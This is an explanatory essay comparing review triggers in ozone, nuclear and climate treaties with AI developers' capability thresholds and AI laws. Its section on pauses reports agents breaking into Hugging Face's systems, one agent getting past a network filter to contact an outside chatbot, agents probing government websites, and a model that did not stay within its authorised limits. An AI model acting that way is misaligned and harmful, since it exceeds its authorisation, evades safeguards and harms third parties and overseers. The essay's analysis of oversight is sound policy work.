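The German law was more ambitious than the Swiss schedule, which guaranteed only a price and allowed emissions to miss the target again. It required the transport sector to return to its emissions limits. No simple formula could have guaranteed that, because cutting transport emissions takes charging stations and railways as well as higher prices. Formulas suit problems where adjusting one number strongly affects the danger.

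A formula could still have served as a fallback. Germany has charged a carbon price on petrol, diesel and heating fuels since 2021. The law could have raised that price by a fixed amount whenever the cabinet failed, within six months, to adopt a programme that the experts considered adequate. Ministers who disliked the price rise would have had a reason to agree on something better. But closing a gap of 261 million tonnes would have required a steep rise, which parliament would have been more likely than a small one to repeal before it took effect.

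## Scheduled treaty reviews: ozone, nuclear weapons and climate

Germany's climate law required ministers to respond to bad emissions figures but let them decide how. Treaties with scheduled reviews face the same difficulty, but with nearly 200 governments instead of one cabinet. A review clause does not by itself give the parties power to change a treaty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, in force since 1970) and the Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) all have regular reviews, but those reviews have very different powers.

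| Review | What it can produce | Agreement needed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Tighter limits on chemicals the treaty already covers | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote | Binds every party, normally after six months |
| NPT, every five years | A political document | Consensus | None |
| NPT, 1995 only | An extension of the treaty | A majority of all parties | Binds every party |
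| Paris Agreement | A joint assessment, then new national pledges | Consensus on the assessment; each government writes its own pledge | A duty to submit a pledge, but not to achieve it |

### From a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began with modest limits. The Montreal Protocol's original *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required them to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20 percent below that level from July 1993 and 50 percent below it from July 1998.

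The last of these steps would apply by default unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total CFC consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place, however many others wanted to drop it.

UNEP's *Article 6* requires the parties to the Montreal Protocol to assess its controls at least every four years from 1990, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must appoint expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. The parties can then adjust the limits based on the assessment. Proposed changes must be circulated six months before the meeting. If every effort at consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and needs no ratification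 by national parliaments.

At first the majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption, which favoured the big industrial economies. The parties replaced that condition in 1990, and the current version of UNEP's *Article 2* requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. If 40 developing and 20 industrial countries voted, an adjustment would need 40 votes, including at least 21 from developing countries and 11 from industrial ones.

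The parties soon used this power. UNEP's *Final Report* on an early working group records a proposal, based on new information, to end CFC production by the end of the century and all consumption by 2005. The parties went further at their next two major meetings. The table shows the limits for developed countries and their dates of legal effect. The dates come from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991) and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

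| Meeting | Limit on CFC consumption | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% below 1986 from mid-1993, 50% below from mid-1998 | 1 January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | Full phase-out by 2000 | 7 March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% below 1986 from January 1994, full phase-out by January 1996 | 22 September 1993 |

In just over five years, the parties replaced a 50 percent cut due in 1998 with a complete phase-out due in 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further adjustments adopted in 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018.

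The adjustment power covers only chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

### Substitutes, trade and money

The parties could vote to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, but people still needed another way to keep food cold. Manufacturers developed substitutes, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone but do less harm. The parties accepted HCFCs as a temporary solution in 1990 and later restricted them as well.

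The treaty also limited trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* explains that this stopped companies from moving their factories there and exporting back to treaty members. Countries that stayed outside the treaty risked losing supplies and customers.

Developing countries had done little to cause the problem and could least afford new equipment. They received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, help from a Multilateral Fund. Donors had provided more than $3 billion through it by 2014, according to a UNEP meeting report.

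Annual production of all the controlled substances fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes in 2010, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone*. In 2018 the United Nations expected the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century.

### One binding decision on nuclear weapons

The NPT bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the Security Council's permanent members) must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. According to the *Text of the Treaty* published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), a conference had to decide after 25 years, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

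The treaty did not specify what would happen if the conference made no decision. Thomas Graham, general counsel of the US arms control agency, argued before the conference that the treaty would then continue. If he was right, governments unhappy about the slow pace of disarmament could not credibly threaten to let it expire.

They still had some leverage, because the nuclear powers badly wanted a clear and permanent extension. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking it to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). By May 1995 a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors among the 175 delegations (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995). Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, avoided a divisive vote by asking the parties to agree that a majority existed. They adopted the extension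 without a vote, along with two decisions on reviews and disarmament and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

Malaysia protested that the extension gave the nuclear powers "carte blanche". It and 13 other countries had supported extending the treaty for rolling periods of 25 years. Malaysia said this would have made the treaty permanent in effect while keeping a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers' conduct. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, records a lasting dispute over whether the extension was conditional on the promises adopted with it. In 1996, as promised, governments completed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but it has still not entered into force. Malaysia was right that the non-nuclear countries were giving up their best chance to bargain.

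Since then the parties have had only the five-yearly conferences, which make decisions by consensus. Six of the 11 held so far (1980, 1990, 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026) ended without an agreed outcome. Agreement has not guaranteed action either. In 2000 all parties accepted 13 practical steps toward disarmament, but several nuclear powers disavowed them at the next conference, according to *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

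The conferences cannot tighten the treaty itself. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board. Even then, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

### The conference of 2026

The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 after four weeks. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes a draft that shrank from 13 pages to eight as drafters removed whatever governments could not accept. The United States insisted on keeping the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

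Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the primary cause but also describes a system under wider strain. The drafting history supports the point about wider strain. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. An agreed document would therefore have required little of them, though it would have set up structured discussions of their national reports at the next conference.

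The United States proposed separately adopting the draft's paragraphs on strengthening the review process. Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), so the parties could not agree even on how to improve treaty reviews. The next conference is due in 2031.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the failure left every existing legal duty in place. A treaty that required consensus for renewal would have ended that day. Indefinite extension weakened the non-nuclear countries' bargaining position, but it also meant that a dispute over one paragraph could not end the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons.

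### New climate pledges every five years

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge and submits a new one every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Before each round, the countries review their joint progress toward keeping warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to 1.5°C. This review, called the global stocktake, is meant to inform the pledges, but it cannot change them and does not assess individual countries.

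The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. It found that the world was not on track to meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, and that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall 43 percent from their 2019 level by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035. Governments called on one another to help triple renewable power capacity by 2030 and transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, but they didn't assign any country a share of either task.

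Pledges for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline, including the United States, which President Trump had ordered to withdraw from the agreement three weeks before it. China, India and the European Union missed the deadline, and there was no penalty for being late. In November 2025, when the UN climate secretariat had pledges from 113 parties, it estimated that global emissions would fall about 12 percent below their 2019 level by 2035, a fifth of the cut named in the stocktake.

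Defenders of the pledge cycle point to the long-term fall in projected warming since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. At that time, UNEP projected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century. By 2025 it projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges, and 2.8°C under the policies then in place. Critics reply that solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same decade, and that many governments would have acted anyway for domestic reasons. Neither side can test its claim against a comparable world without the agreement.

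The latest round supports the critics. UNEP's estimate of warming if all pledges are kept fell by about 0.3°C in a year, but UNEP attributed 0.1°C of that to changes in its methods and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. The cycle gives governments a regular occasion to do more and exposes those that do not, though there is little evidence so far that the first stocktake made them do much more than they already intended.

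### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

The ozone reviews differ from the nuclear and climate reviews in that new evidence led to a decision that could bind all parties. But governments may have tightened the ozone limits because doing so was cheap, with the review procedure making little difference.

A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in March 1988 that it would stop. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the 1992 decision to bring the phaseout forward to reports that the ozone layer was thinning faster. But *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*, in the trade magazine Chemical Week, notes that the new dates matched plans the United States and Europe had already announced. Most countries then met most of their targets well ahead of schedule, according to UNEP's *Success in the making*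 (2012), so the legal limits probably did not drive their cuts.

Replacing CFCs was also a far smaller task than replacing coal, oil and gas, which supply most of the world's energy. Nuclear powers regard their weapons as a guarantee of survival. Governments were probably willing to tighten the ozone limits largely because doing so cost little.

It does not explain why the limits spread so quickly to governments that had made no such plans. The London meeting of June 1990 allows a comparison within the same treaty. The meeting adopted adjustments that bound every party from March 1991. It also adopted an amendment to add further chemicals, but the amendment had to wait for ratifications until August 1992 and then applied only to countries that had ratified it. The two measures covered different chemicals, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the same governments approved both. The adjustments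 took effect 17 months sooner because they did not need ratification.

Agreement was hard to reach at the 1995 NPT conference. The parties could not agree on a joint review of how well countries had carried out the treaty, which needed consensus, but they did settle the treaty's future, which needed only a majority. Opponents of indefinite extension knew they could lose a vote, so they had reason to negotiate. The parties to the Montreal Protocol appear never to have needed a formal vote on an adjustment, perhaps for the same reason. But the 1995 majority only preserved existing duties, and it could not have imposed new ones on the nuclear powers.

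Chemical companies knew that the parties could tighten the limits every few years, which made investing in substitutes safer. Better substitutes in turn made the next tightening cheaper. The Multilateral Fund lowered the cost for countries that might otherwise have resisted.

Governments accept such a procedure only if they expect to find its results acceptable. The countries in the UN climate talks have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus, and oil exporters have long opposed majority voting. The countries with the most to lose from letting the Paris stocktake set national limits would first have to consent to it.

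## AI developers' own capability thresholds, 2023–2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models choose what to measure, set the thresholds, run the tests and decide how to respond. They have also changed their rules without needing anyone's consent. Governments have less freedom under the Paris Agreement, where each writes its own climate pledge but all face a joint review. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed threshold rules in 2023. By the end of 2026, both had declared that models had reached some of their thresholds, and both had rewritten the rules.

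### An if-then commitment, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind these rules in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He calls the rules if-then commitments. If an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays the model's release or further development until it does.

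In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one.

The ideal test would give determined novices basic equipment and access to the model, and tell them to make the weapon. A control group would have only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the role of a future model and advise the volunteers by chat. The transcripts show where novices get stuck, and researchers can turn those moments into questions for a real model.

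Most tests in 2024 were sets of questions deliberately made easier than the real task. A low score on such a test suggests that a model isn't dangerous, but a high score is inconclusive. If people without AI score 40 percent on a set of laboratory questions and a model scores 25 percent, the model is unlikely to be much help with the harder job of making a weapon. If the model scores 70 percent, it may be dangerous, or it may be good at written questions but of little use in a laboratory.

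Testers can also miss an ability because they prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools. They can wrongly conclude that a model has an ability when it has only memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

His example requires two safeguards. Even determined users must be reliably unable to get the advice from the model, which a company can check by having specialists try. Terrorists must also be very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it.

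This design is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. People who think the danger is near get safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever come expect to pay for little more than testing.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if it could "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", a threshold Karnofsky found less specific than his own tripwire. At ASL-3, Anthropic promised strong measures against misuse and security good enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights". It also committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to keep these promises.

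OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could deploy only models with a "post-mitigation score" of medium or below, and had to stop developing any model whose score was critical. Because these scores took safeguards into account, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if it judged that its filters had reduced the risk to medium.

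Google DeepMind's framework was looser. It did not specify which safeguards each threshold required, and if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop work "or implement additional protocols".

Anthropic added detail to its capability thresholds in March 2025. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company would strengthen security before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. It promised a similar response if a model could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much.

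The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it had dropped the framework's two lower levels. A model rated High now needed adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needed them both during development and before release, whereas the earlier framework had required OpenAI to stop development at that level. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

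### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception is very wide, because a developer in a close race can nearly always say that its lead is not significant.

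Anthropic argued that blindly following the old rule while its rivals pressed ahead would not make the world safer. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic's review credited the old policy with improving safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But Anthropic also found that the thresholds had not produced agreement on how much risk a given model posed, especially in biology, and that governments had acted very slowly. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, advocated the change. He considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

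The new policy includes a roadmap of planned safeguards and a Risk Report every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and the trust that oversees the company can block major advances in capability. The ASL-3 safeguards continue. The policy also sets out what Anthropic thinks every developer should have to do, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do all of it alone. In a second article on the rewrite, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

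Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still thinks that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

The reversal resembles Kydland and Prescott's problem of time inconsistency. In 2023 a promise to stop could reassure officials, attract cautious employees and encourage rivals to promise the same. By 2026 Anthropic had already received those benefits, and only the drawbacks of stopping remained. A pause by one company probably achieves much less than a joint one. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so competition was a foreseeable reason to want to escape the promise.

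### When models reached the thresholds

| Date | Threshold | Model | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4 | Filters against weapons advice and tighter security |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's High in biology | ChatGPT agent | Release with added safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | Release with added safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | Restricted release |

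The first three declarations were precautions. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that they had reached that level. This is a natural result of tests that can show a model is below a threshold but cannot show it is above one. Both companies acted on uncertainty, whereas the NRC, according to its inspector general, came to require absolute proof of danger at Davis-Besse.

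The safeguards cost far less than a halt would have, and all three models went on sale. These cases show that the companies will add filters and security when a threshold requires it, but not whether either company would have kept a valuable model off the market.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

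Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards had lowered its score to medium, two levels below critical. The later framework required safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards did. The threshold led OpenAI to stop some work and withhold the model's full cyber abilities from most users. OpenAI still released the model commercially, with a rating that had once ruled out further development.

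OpenAI declared Critical in cybersecurity only about seven months after it reached High. At that pace, if new security takes a year to build, a developer that starts work when it reaches one level will not finish before it reaches the next.

### Pauses after incidents and by choice

OpenAI's longer stoppages in 2026 followed incidents. In July, during a security test, its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

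On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

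On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones.

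A public incident is hard to explain away and puts the company under immediate pressure, but it is a lagging indicator because the agents have already escaped. A voluntary pause can come earlier, though outsiders cannot know in advance when it will begin or what would end it. Anthropic will itself judge whether its progress by January is satisfactory, and will extend its delay if it is not.

These decisions stopped more work than the capability thresholds did, which gives some support to the case for discretion that Anthropic made in February. The support is limited because the thresholds had already led both companies to build up the testing and security teams that a useful pause depends on. OpenAI was also dealing with the July attack and the approaching Critical threshold in the same weeks, so their effects are hard to separate.

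### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the point where its models speed up its AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The worry is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which each model helps to build a better one sooner and leaves people less time to check it. By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have security that could stop the best-resourced hackers and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

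Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). The evidence included Anthropic's own research tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of it was not public.

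In July Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' output. He used Anthropic's published figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research as a whole had sped up by less than that. Using several economic models, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce, provided the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the company's progress, because researchers may have to share limited computing power.

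Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", so its models had not crossed the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

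The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Released models alone would have shown less acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October.

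METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that number. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

The 80 percent matters because Anthropic's test counts only AI's contribution. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of doubling it. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25, since 80 percent of an increase of 1.25 is 1. A total of 2.25 is well within METR's range, so two people could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

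The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the 1.9 figure because Claude Mythos, one of the models in the series, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. For example, if models gained 10 points a year and then 19 in the latest year, but 5 of the 19 came from one unusually large run, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's estimate for Anthropic is also 1.4.

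Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the index was only the part of METR's reasoning that readers could see, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

The index may overstate progress on messier work because it covers tasks that are easy to mark. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up. METR, however, saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

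### Who decides that the line has been crossed?

Anthropic defined the capability threshold, holds nearly all the evidence and decides whether the threshold has been met. Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for its scaling policy, is a co-founder of the company, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The company has to rule on a fact that could disrupt its own plans, as American presidents did when certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb.

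Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The August finding of "less than a factor of 2" was therefore literally accurate, but no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Karnofsky's buffer was meant for such cases. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

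METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its larger weakness as a check is that Anthropic controlled what it could publish. In October, METR did a lighter review of another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review but removed nothing from it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November, Anthropic removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal.

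McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real if the report describes what works. A regulator could still read the full text in confidence, as bank examiners read a bank's internal records, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the company's word.

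Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Soon afterwards, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expected of its next models. It was still evaluating the implications. The outside review may have hastened this admission, though McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood. METR had no power to require Anthropic to make a finding or respond to one.

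Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in the title of their paper, that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". If tests can no longer distinguish between strong models, developers will rely more on interviews, internal data and judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Learning from experience or moving the line?

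The companies have a good argument for revising their early rules. Karnofsky's primer presented the first commitments as experiments that would teach developers what worked, and the science of testing for dangerous abilities was very young. A threshold based on a poor test can stop harmless work or miss a real danger. Regulators helped no one by keeping Davis-Besse's leak limit at its 1973 value long after better measurement was possible.

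Revisions have both tightened and loosened these policies. Anthropic's March 2025 update added detail about state weapons programmes and automated research, and Mowshowitz notes that version 3.0 requires protection against insiders who might steal a model.

Anthropic changed that last requirement in May 2025, about a week before it announced the ASL-3 safeguards. The amended security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could reasonably say that few firms can stop a determined employee with privileged access. But it had not needed to settle the question until the standard was about to apply, and by amending the standard then, it in effect gave itself a waiver.

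Anthropic's pause pledge followed a similar course. The company made it when no model was close to the highest thresholds and withdrew it in February 2026. Within nine months, it said it had crossed its research threshold. The timing does not prove that Anthropic expected this and changed the rule to avoid pausing. Its argument about rivals would have been just as valid if no model had been near the threshold.

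Outsiders could more easily tell whether a developer had changed a threshold because of what it had learned or was backing away from a commitment if the developer published the evidence for each change and said whether any current or planned model would have crossed the old threshold. A delay before a looser rule took effect would also help, because the old rule would still apply to the model that prompted the change. A company could still correct a bad test, but it would be harder to declare a test bad only when a valuable model was about to fail it.

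## Triggers in AI law and in the proposals of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own thresholds, which a developer cannot do with thresholds set by statute. The European Union and several American states now have AI laws with numerical thresholds, based mainly on how much computation went into training a model. A developer that crosses one has to test, document and report, but does not automatically have to stop. In late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI proposed triggers that would hold models back.

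### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act sets a trigger based on the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. The Act then classes it as a model with systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the Union. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

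A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on what the model can do. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, whereas at Davis-Besse it was in practice on the regulator.

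The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the size of the training data. The Act allows the Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but that takes a separate decision and does not follow from the compute figure.

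California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has a compute threshold ten times as high and adds a revenue threshold for its heavier duties. The table combines figures from PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, with the bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
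| SB 53, all frontier developers | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also use compute and revenue thresholds, and the duties they impose likewise concern disclosure, assessment or audit.

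In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

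### Computation as an early warning

Developers can count training computation before a model exists. A common approximation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about a month. The company has to reserve those chips well ahead, and for that reason the Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, expects providers to know early that they will cross the threshold. Few of the indicators in nuclear or bank regulation give notice before the hazard exists at all.

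Compute measures what went into a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Abilities that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, half the EU threshold. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, an analysis that LexisNexis (2025) published soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its unusually cheap models, makes the same objection. It also cites distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, and reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability for relatively little computation.

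Cheaper chips cause the opposite error. As more companies can afford to train models with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold covers models that are far behind the frontier. A legislator who wants the threshold to reflect how dangerous models are may therefore have reasons both to lower it and to raise it.

These errors matter less in Europe than in California, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that used little computation, while SB 53 excludes all models below its computing threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists that exclusion among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

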